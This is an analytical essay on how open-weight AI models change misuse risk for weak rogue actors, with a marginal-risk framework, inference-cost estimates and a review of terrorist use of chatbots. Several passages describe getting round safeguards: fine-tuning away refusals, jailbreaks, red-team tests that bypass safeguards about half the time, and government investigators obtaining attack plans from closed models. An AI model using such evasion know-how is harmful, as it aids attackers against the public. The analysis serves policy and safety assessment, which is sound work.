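# Open-weight models and weaker rogue actors: which misuse problems open weights worsen and which they barely change

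## Open weights, computing power and weak actors

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Llama, from Meta. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers its developer controls, and people can use it only through a service. On general tests, the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much this helps people who want to do harm.

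How much open weights worsen a misuse problem depends heavily on how much computing power the misuse requires. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the model, but not the computers to run it at scale. Generating a page of instructions takes very little computing, while running thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) for weeks takes a great deal. Any single verdict on open weights will therefore be wrong for some harms.

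### Weights, training and inference

A model's weights are a long list of numbers that store everything the model has learned. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law scholar Sharma (2026) points out that anyone who downloads the weights can copy them, keep them for good and run the model on private machines.

During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model and adjusts its weights a little at a time, usually on a large cluster of specialised chips. Most of that expense comes before release. Inference is the running of the finished model, and inference compute is the computing it takes, which must be paid for with every use. A person who downloads the weights gets the result of the training for free but still has to pay for inference. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that weighs both sides, recalls an older fear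 that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could act as a frontier laboratory. As it turned out, people can use a published model but cannot improve on it the way a frontier laboratory would.

Providers price inference per million tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. At an illustrative price of $5 per million, a very long technical conversation of 100,000 tokens costs 50 cents. If 5,000 agents running on the same weights each produce 50 tokens a second for two weeks, they produce about 300 billion tokens, which cost $1.5 million.

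Large models also need powerful hardware. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model from October 2026, has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 552 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters, runs on a powerful laptop, but smaller models are generally weaker. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores twenty-three points below. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the cost of infrastructure and computing was the most common complaint about open models, at 27%.

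Those developers have legitimate budgets and run products for many users. A weak actor with one question doesn't need to buy hardware, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. A host can monitor its customers and ban them, much as the developer of a closed model can. But the customer can move to a less careful host, or rent a machine and load the weights onto it.

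### What a developer loses on publication

Safeguards are the refusals that a developer trains into a model, plus the filters, monitoring and account bans that a service can add. Of these, a downloaded copy of the weights includes only the refusals.

A developer that sells its model as a service can monitor requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. It can also patch a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals) after someone discovers it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* stresses this advantage of closed models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar use of control in October 2026. Anthropic reported that outsiders were sending huge volumes of requests to extract the abilities of its Claude models, and it changed the service in response, for example by restricting users from editing a conversation's history.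 A developer cannot make such changes to copies of a model that others have downloaded.

Developers cannot withdraw open weights once they have published them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point in July 2026, adding that developers also find it very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by companies on the other side of the debate, acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the user can remove them with further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

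A developer that publishes its weights gives up less safety than it would if closed services blocked all misuse. The same House committee describes Chinese AI companies using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American closed models. If companies can do that on an industrial scale, a patient criminal can presumably get a few answers past the same controls. How well those controls work varies with the kind of request.

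### Who counts as a weak actor

A weak actor is a person or small group with bad intent, little money, few specialists and no large computing cluster. Two fraudsters who want to break into bank accounts would count. So would a loner with no laboratory training who hopes to make a pathogen, or someone who makes fake sexual images of an acquaintance. A ransomware gang with millions in the bank is a borderline case, and a state intelligence service is well outside the definition.

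In his statement, Amodei worries mainly that authoritarian governments will build AI more powerful than America's. He considers open weights irrelevant to that worry, since the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret and gives only to its army. He also worries that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and he thinks open weights potentially add to that risk because controls are lost once the weights are released.

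It can be hard to tell whether a weak or a strong actor carried out a real attack. The House committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Either kind of actor could have obtained these tools, so the tools alone are not enough to identify the attacker.

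Weak actors often fail for reasons unconnected with AI. The Astral Codex Ten essay notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. It predicts that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so governments would react after the first small successes. The essay also gives the best objection to this prediction: attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempts between those two points. This objection has some force, because a median of zero describes the usual attempt and gives little guidance about the worst one.

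### Access without computing power

The distinction between access and computing power comes from a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and related subjects. The exchange was prompted by "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on how states should handle AI far more capable than people. The LessWrong post presenting the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, includes a plan to keep both high-end chips and the most advanced weights away from rogue actors.

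One commenter read the paper as assuming that nobody can stop major states from building or stealing frontier AI, so the only lasting advantage is the amount of inference compute. On that reading, the commenter wrote, open weights make it trivial for weaker rogue actors to get a model but do not help them with inference compute. Another participant replied that inference costs almost nothing if the bad actor only wants clear instructions for a dangerous weapon and a little help with laboratory errors. Another comment defended the framing as a way to distinguish between the problems that open weights can cause, instead of blaming open weights equally for everything.

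Both commenters can be right, because they had different harms in mind. A harm is low-compute if a weak actor can afford its AI part, and high-compute if that part costs far more than he can pay. A shortage of chips offers no protection against low-compute harms, and publishing the weights may remove the last obstacle that AI developers control. For high-compute harms, the weights alone barely help the actor. As prices fall, more harms become low-compute. By Mozilla's count, the price of running the cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months.

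The exchange contains no measurements, and "trivial" describes the price of an answer, not whether it is correct or whether a novice could act on it. The limiting factor, meaning the step or resource that currently stops the actor from causing the harm, may also be something other than AI. Another commenter on the paper argued this using the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The group behind it worked for a long time to make nerve gas and killed 13 people, which the commenter compared to the toll of a lone gunman at a school. Better advice on spreading the gas might have raised the number, but the commenter thought such attacks would still compare poorly with bombs or knives. This is one person's reading of one case, and it would not apply to a pathogen that spreads by itself.

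### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight release he took the day the weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score:

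lag at release = date of the open weights − date of the first closed model with at least that score

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

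Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Other methods give similar figures. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and itself estimates 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla also converts this lag into a difference in ability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models do. If the length doubled every four months, the same lag would mean a factor of about 2.1, so the gap in ability can widen even when the lag stays constant.

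The lag is an incomplete measure for judging misuse. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Weak actors cannot use those models, but they may give defenders more warning than the published figure suggests. A general index also averages across skills. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, yet British and American government testers found it well below other frontier models in cyber skills, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

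The comparison also assumes that each open-weight model runs on whatever hardware it needs, so someone limited to a single graphics chip is more than 93 days behind. Two other factors can make the gap smaller. First, users can improve a model after its release. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 without the long step-by-step reasoning of later models, but a LessWrong commenter pointed out that by early 2025 anyone could add it cheaply with about a thousand worked examples. Second, the index measures what a closed model can do for an ordinary customer. A criminal gets less from a closed model if its safeguards block his requests, so the best open-weight model may already be the strongest one available to him.

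### The dispute of 2026

The political argument has mostly concerned Chinese models and American companies. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and officials in Washington revived earlier efforts at de facto bans on foreign open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The options included sanctions, liability for American firms that host Chinese models, and the Entity List, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict trade with listed companies. In June, Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) had reported that the administration held off adding DeepSeek to that list after an interagency panel approved the step. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and more than 200 other organisations objected in their letter of 24 July. They argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition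 and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei opposes a ban and accepts much of the letter, but he doubts that broad access favours defenders, above all in biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare and the defence could take years. He wants tighter chip controls on China, action against industrial-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Critics, including Trump adviser David Sacks, reply that such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). By September, Sharma writes, Congress had restricted only the government's own purchases, and in October the Department of Homeland Security shut DeepSeek out of federal civilian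 procurement. In November two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reported that they fear American business will come to depend on Chinese models as rural telephone carriers once depended on Huawei equipment. They recommend an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access, citing lower costs across industries, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). Rules about what American firms may buy or host do little about weak actors, who, as Amodei observes, are unlikely to be legitimate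 American businesses. Testing before release could keep a dangerous model from being published and so from reaching them, but he concedes that it would have to be global and include China.

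## Working out what a release adds to what an actor already has

A person who wants to do harm already has a search engine, several closed models, older open-weight models and whatever help other people will give. These make up the baseline, which is what the person could do without the new release. Marginal risk is the risk the release adds to that baseline. An assessor who skips the comparison may blame a new model for harms that would have happened anyway.

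### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-stage method for making this comparison, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The paper tries the method on two harms: automated searches for software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) and digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented.

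The assessor first defines the threat by specifying the harm, who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cyberattack" is too broad, because finding a flaw and writing malware are separate tasks. The assessor then considers the risk that exists without open models. People made fake sexual images in Photoshop long before image generators existed, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Attackers looking for software flaws already had free automated tools. Third, the assessor considers existing defences, such as spam filters, image takedown schemes, criminal law, and bounties for reporting flaws.

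The assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth stage. There was plenty of evidence for sexual images. Users could train an open image model further to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared the modified model, non-experts could use it easily. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models to detect vulnerabilities. At the fifth stage, the assessor considers how easy it is to defend against the added risk. Image models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody could realistically stop them spreading, though platforms could still remove the images and the models tailored for abuse. Software defenders could run flaw-finding tools on their own systems first. At the last stage, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions.

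Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images and low for vulnerability detection. For vulnerabilities, they assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That judgement dates from February 2024 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but because the assumptions are explicit, a later assessor knows what to recheck. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they could not show on their own that open weights had increased it.

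The US government took up the idea within months. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president from a Commerce Department agency, counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for models with published weights than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies such as search engines, and greater for future open models than for those already published. The agency found such risks hard to assess, partly because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify a restriction might come too late. It recommended monitoring the risks and keeping the option to impose restrictions. President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report in January 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*. Later that year, OpenAI made a similar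 comparison before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss.

### A formula for added harm

Kapoor and colleagues did not turn their framework into arithmetic. A simple way to do so is to treat the harm in a year as the product of three terms:

harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

added harm = harm with the release − harm without it

Suppose people attempt a certain fraud 200 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The harm is $100,000 a year. If a release raises both the number of attempts and the chance of success by a fifth, to 240 and 6%, the harm rises 44% to $144,000. But the people making the extra attempts may be worse at fraud than those who were already trying. If the 40 extra attempts each have a 1% chance of success and everyone else's chance stays at 5%, the harm rises only to $104,000. The added harm therefore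 depends heavily on who makes the extra attempts.

Open weights can increase the number of attempts because someone who runs a model on his own machine is not deterred by the risk of losing an account or leaving a record with a provider. When software makes the attempts, as in automated phishing, their number also depends on inference compute, which the release does not supply. Each attempt can also become more likely to succeed, because the user can remove the model's refusals, train it on specialised material and keep asking questions until a plan works, and because no provider can notice the plan and alert the police. The damage from each success is probably the hardest for a release to change, since it usually depends on materials, targets and emergency services, though good advice could lead an attacker to a more destructive method.

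These terms can affect one another. NTIA warned that more cyberattacks might overwhelm law enforcement, which would raise every attacker's chance of success. The formula also gives an average, which is a poor summary of rare disasters. An average of one death a year could mean one death every year, or a single attack in a thousand years that kills a thousand people. For rare disasters, an assessor should report the plausible worst case next to the average.

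### Why a release may change little

A release may add little to what an actor already has because the actor lacks the computing power to use the model. An analyst can check this by estimating how many tokens the task needs, multiplying by the price per token, and comparing the total with what the actor can pay. How secret or dangerous the information is doesn't affect this estimate.

Another possibility is that the limiting factor lies outside AI, in materials, hands-on skill or an audience. NTIA observed that somebody still has to physically produce a pathogen or chemical agent, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment, and that design information may not be the biggest barrier. A propagandist with unlimited text still needs readers. To establish that the limit lies outside AI, an assessor needs records of where past attempts failed, and trials in which people carry out the difficult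 step with and without a model; a model's score on a written exam is not enough.

The same help may also already be available elsewhere. To check, the assessor should put the same requests to each tool in the baseline and compare how accurate the answers are, how much time and money it takes to get them, and how likely the actor is to get caught.

People often treat these arguments as one, especially when discussing biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that information about dangerous pathogens was already on the internet, and cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. They added that information might not be the main barrier. The claim about availability has since weakened, at least for terrorism in general. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a benchmark of 27 models in which about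 a third of responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. That result does not weaken the claim about other barriers, because an attacker with better information may still lack a laboratory.

Any of these reasons can stop applying. Computing gets cheaper, and a model that can diagnose mistakes may make up for some missing skill. If closed services become better at blocking misuse, rogue actors have worse alternatives to an open-weight model, so the same weights add more risk than they did on the day of release. Better safeguards on closed models would still reduce the total harm, but open weights would account for a larger share of what remained.

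### Building the baseline

Every baseline should include search engines, but the assessor should assume a searcher with realistic time and skill. A teenager who does not know the right search term may not find a fact that a chemist could find in an afternoon.

What an actor already has includes closed models, since their safeguards can fail. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. That figure appears alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands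 in material that a model reads, so it is only a rough guide to how often a direct request for a bomb design would succeed.

Someone who gets the same answer from a closed model as from an open one is more likely to be detected, because the provider may be watching. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on attempts to misuse its models. In each case it described, it had disrupted the activity, strengthened its defences and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* presents this as the encouraging part of the story. Anthropic's report is some evidence that monitoring works, though a company can only describe the cases it caught. In the formula, detection lowers the actor's chance of success even after the model has given a harmful answer. A developer loses this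 ability to detect misuse when it publishes the weights.

Nobody can withdraw open models that are already in circulation, so the baseline includes at least what those models can do. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models that users have modified to remove refusals, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A new release matters to someone who can already use these models only if it is more capable, cheaper to run or easier to modify.

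Criminal services are the hardest part of the baseline to assess. Kapoor and colleagues mention dark web advertisements for tools that supposedly automate vulnerability detection, but they could not tell whether any of these tools used open models. An advertisement is weak evidence that a product works. If a service does work and runs on open weights, an earlier release created that part of the baseline, so it would be odd to cite the service as proof that open weights add nothing.

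The baseline also includes human help, which varies widely between actors. A lone attacker may have nobody to ask, while an insurgent group may have experienced bomb-makers and foreign trainers, so the same model adds a different amount for each.

### What real attackers have used

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, tracks cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or people planning mass violence used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it had documented more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools, and had linked them to more than 70 deaths. In one case it cites, a group aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). A separate, narrower count in ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational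 AI* found at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

Closed models feature prominently in public reports of misuse. Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Extremists on Telegram have shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to analysts who spoke to the German broadcaster DW. Their willingness to pay suggests that they found ChatGPT useful, although some of the use may have been for propaganda or ordinary tasks.

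The most detailed account comes from Juelich's 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both main factions had set up AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions with help from contacts linked to Islamic State. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that when one model refused a request, the operatives tried another. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the interviewees' accounts of subscriptions and blocked accounts suggest that the group mostly used online services rather than running models itself.

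Interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, which in the formula mean higher damage and a better chance of success. But Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities, or claim that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Most of the use dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since. Boko Haram also had foreign trainers, laptops and units of five to 20 people whose job was to question the models, so it is not a weak actor in the sense used here. A loner might not do as well against safeguards, and might therefore gain more from a model with no refusals left.

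A tracker of this kind is good evidence of which tools attackers have tried, but weak evidence of what the tools added. A death "linked to" an AI-assisted plot might have occurred without the AI. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, finds it difficult to determine AI's impact in cases such as Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland and a homemade bomb thrown onto subway tracks in New York. A list of known cases also does not show how many people asked for help and gave up, so it cannot be used to calculate the chance of success.

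Investigators are also less likely to discover the use of open models. A closed service may hold logs that they can obtain, while a conversation with a model on someone's own computer can be lost with the machine. GNET warns in another article that locally hosted models can hide the early stages of an attacker's research. The cases therefore support including closed models in the baseline, but the small number of known cases involving locally run models does not show that attackers avoid them.

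### When every step looks small

The main objection to marginal-risk assessment is that each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open-weight model raises a certain harm by 10% over the one before. Each developer could truthfully call its own release a small change, and none would have to answer for the total increase, yet after ten releases the harm would be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10).

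In 2025 OpenAI trained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, then concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues call this standard "a moving target" and also criticise the lack of outside oversight. NTIA had anticipated part of the problem in 2024, cautioning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Yet its own third condition, that future open models must add risk over those already published, lets the baseline move in the same way.

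The usual reply is that withholding one model achieves little when equally capable ones are available, and the gpt-oss case also supports this. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld its model, a malicious user would have had to wait only weeks for a substitute. The benefit of withholding a model is roughly the harm its release would add each month multiplied by the number of months before someone else publishes an equally capable one.

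A release adds little when comparable open models already exist, but this argument does not apply to a model that is clearly ahead of every other open one. Delaying such a release by even a few months could be valuable if defenders used the time to patch software or tighten the screening of DNA orders. And if every developer relies on this argument, each can point to the others and nobody holds back. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework can identify such coordination problems but not solve them.

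Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides specify whose decision they are judging. A single developer choosing whether to publish should compare the model with what people can already get, since it controls only its own release. A government writing a rule for all developers can affect every release the rule covers, so it should use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2024. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo, and an assessor can report results against both. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, goes further and proposes shared tiers of capability, with stricter release conditions for the more dangerous tiers. That would stop the standard from drifting, but only if the major developers in both America and China accepted the tiers and conditions.

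They also argue that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. This is nearly right for very rare harms, since a few years without an incident are compatible with a wide range of risks. It is less convincing for common crimes such as fraud, where several years without an increase would be some evidence of safety.

### Counting defensive benefits

A release can also prevent harm, and the same arithmetic applies. If defenders use a model to fix flaws before attackers find them, the chance of success falls. If they use it to detect an intrusion sooner, the damage per success falls. The assessor can subtract the harm prevented from the harm added:

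net added harm = harm added through misuse − harm prevented through defence

Defensive benefits have to be compared with the baseline as strictly as risks are. A defence that works just as well with a closed model is not a reason to publish weights. NTIA gives an example that seems to depend on openness: an organisation can use an open model to look for threats in sensitive data without sending the data to another company. Academic and independent researchers can also study and modify the weights to find weaknesses. But NTIA adds that many developers do their most effective cyber-defence research internally, which limits how much credit open weights deserve.

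How well people can defend themselves also varies by harm. Kapoor and colleagues expected software defenders to gain more than attackers from automated analysis, because defenders have better access to their own systems. They saw no comparable advantage for victims of fake sexual images, who have no vulnerability to patch. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that terrorist groups have rarely been as innovative as people assume, and predicts that AI will bring advances in counterterrorism too. But security services can probably buy or build what they need without public weights, so most of that benefit would exist anyway.

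An attacker can use a model on the day it is released, while a hospital may take months to install patches that the same model helped write. An assessor who compares only the eventual benefits to attackers and defenders will miss the harm done in the meantime.

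## Estimating how much computing a harm needs and who can afford it

An attacker gains from a new open-weight model only if he can pay to run it. His budget has to cover failed attempts as well as the successful one, and somebody must also pay to set the model up. Any estimate of these costs is crude, but a crude estimate is often enough because many harms cost either a few dollars or a few million to carry out.

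### Cost per success

cost per attempt = tokens per attempt × price per token

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose an attempt takes two million tokens at $15 per million and succeeds 5% of the time. Each attempt costs $30, so each success costs $600 on average. Twenty attempts cost $600, but there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all of them fail. For a 90% chance of at least one success, an actor needs 45 attempts, which cost $1,350.

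The length of the final answer is a poor guide to the number of tokens, because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for that too. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company Hyperstack ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on rented machines. When asked to say in one sentence who it was, the model produced 135 tokens, of which 109 were reasoning. A short arithmetic problem took 202 tokens at the low reasoning setting and 344 at the high one, with the same correct answer. Testers can count the tokens used in simulated cyberattacks, but for harms that nobody has simulated, the assessor may have to give a range.

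The chance of success is harder to estimate. The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a fact the model doesn't know, more attempts cost more money without making success more likely.

The actor must also be able to tell when an attempt has succeeded. Software can often check automatically whether code works, so failed attempts cost little beyond the tokens. A person following instructions for a physical process may have to buy materials and try it. If each trial costs $500 in materials, the cost per success in the example rises from $600 to ($30 + $500) ÷ 0.05, or $10,600. Free tokens would reduce that only to $10,000, so computing would not be the limiting factor.

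### The entry cost of a very large model

Running a model takes enough memory to load it and enough computation to produce each token. Some models need far more memory than their computation per token would suggest. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. Most of the parameters sit in blocks called experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in memory. K3 therefore needs the memory of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model but does roughly the calculation of a 104-billion-parameter one.

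Moonshot publishes most of the weights at about four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which implies a size of about 1.4 terabytes. Hyperstack's download, which included everything else in the files, was 1.56 terabytes. No single graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, has nearly that much memory.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used open-source program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. These are among the chips with the most memory, and even so K3 barely fits on one machine with eight B300s. With the slightly older B200, the minimum is 16. A separate setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, advises using several machines for heavy traffic.

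Hyperstack got K3 working on 32 H100s, an older chip with about 80 gigabytes of memory. Nineteen H100s have enough memory to hold the weights, but Hyperstack's method splits the model evenly across the chips, and K3's dimensions allow a split into 16 or 32 parts and nothing in between. Dividing the size of the weights by the memory of a chip therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of chips, and an assessor should look for a setup that somebody has run. Someone willing to run the model much more slowly could keep most of the weights in cheaper ordinary memory.

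### Ways of getting the computing

Most weak actors cannot afford to buy the hardware. A user in the online discussion *Will there be an official system requirements report?* estimated that 35 H100s cost $875,000 to $1.4 million. The figure is rough and the source is weak, but the order of magnitude is right. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, so $1 million would rent them for about 21 months. Buying makes sense only for an actor who needs the hardware almost constantly or badly wants to avoid dealing with a cloud company.

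Renting greatly reduces the entry cost. Hyperstack set up a working copy of K3 from scratch in about 52 minutes for about $55. Newer chips cost more per hour but produce tokens much faster. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $10.85 per hour for a B300 on 28 November, so eight would cost about $87 an hour, or $2,083 a day.

A person who rents a large machine for himself uses it inefficiently. In Hyperstack's test, which was not tuned for speed, four simultaneous requests produced a total of 14 tokens a second. At $64 an hour, that is about $1,270 per million tokens. Hyperstack also cites a vLLM test in which eight newer GB300 chips gave a single user 331 tokens a second, with a small model drafting text for K3 to check. If eight rented B300s were as fast, a million tokens would cost about $73. To lower that to $15, the B300s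 would need to produce about 1,600 tokens a second, which means serving many conversations at once.

The lone renter therefore pays several times more per token than a customer of a hosting company, but he may not care. Eight hours on eight B300s cost about $700 and could produce more than nine million tokens. He could load a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and no model provider would see what he asked.

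He may still have trouble finding a machine. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand for GPUs in 2026, with H100 rents up 40%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows the median hourly rent for the newest generation of chips rising from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the listings behind the median change from month to month. Rents can rise while the price of a given level of AI ability falls, because newer chips and better software produce more tokens per hour.

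Someone who buys tokens from a host pays no entry cost. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026) lists $15 per million output tokens, $3 per million input tokens, and $0.30 per million for input that the service has recently processed and stored. Doubleword, another host, also charges $15 for immediate output, but only $7.50 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. The discount suits a propagandist who wants a large batch of articles, but it is much less useful for an agent, which needs the result of each step before it can choose the next.

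A criminal can also use stolen accounts at someone else's expense, but subscriptions limit how much each account can run at once. Moonshot's most expensive plan, at $199 a month, allows four agent tasks at a time and eight concurrent subtasks. Even if each subtask counted as a separate agent, running 10,000 agents would take 1,250 stolen accounts. A criminal could run up a much larger bill with a stolen key to the pay-per-token service, but the key's owner or the provider would probably notice. Theft is therefore a poor way to run a large operation for weeks, although it works well for getting a few answers.

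A weak actor can also settle for a smaller model. Some run on a powerful laptop, so the entry cost is a few thousand dollars, or nothing if the actor already owns one, and the running cost is mostly electricity. But smaller models are less likely to succeed. If a small model costs 30 cents per attempt but succeeds once in 5,000 attempts, each success costs $1,500, more than twice as much as in the earlier example, where each attempt cost $30. This disadvantage disappears for tasks that small models already do well, such as writing a convincing phishing email.

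### A conversation and a fleet of agents

At K3's list price, a million output tokens cost $15. A long troubleshooting conversation, in which someone keeps describing what went wrong and asking what to try next, might use that many. Input tokens are cheaper, so any mix of a million billed tokens costs at most $15.

The cost can be somewhat higher if the million tokens make up a single conversation, because the model has to process the earlier messages again at every turn. In a conversation with 100 turns of 10,000 tokens each, the model reprocesses about 50 million tokens, which adds another $15 at the stored-input price. This brings the total to about $30, which is still less than many people pay each month for a phone.

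At the other extreme, 10,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second produce:

10,000 × 50 × 86,400 seconds = 43.2 billion tokens a day

At $15 per million output tokens, that costs about $648,000 a day, not counting input. An actor who rented machines instead would need roughly 310, each with eight B300s, if every machine produced 1,600 tokens a second. That is about 2,500 of the most sought-after chips on the market.

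These two totals need to be compared with an attacker's budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that before developers test a model, they describe the attacker they have in mind using six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The table shows the most that an actor at the top of each of the first four tiers could buy if he spent his whole budget on K3.

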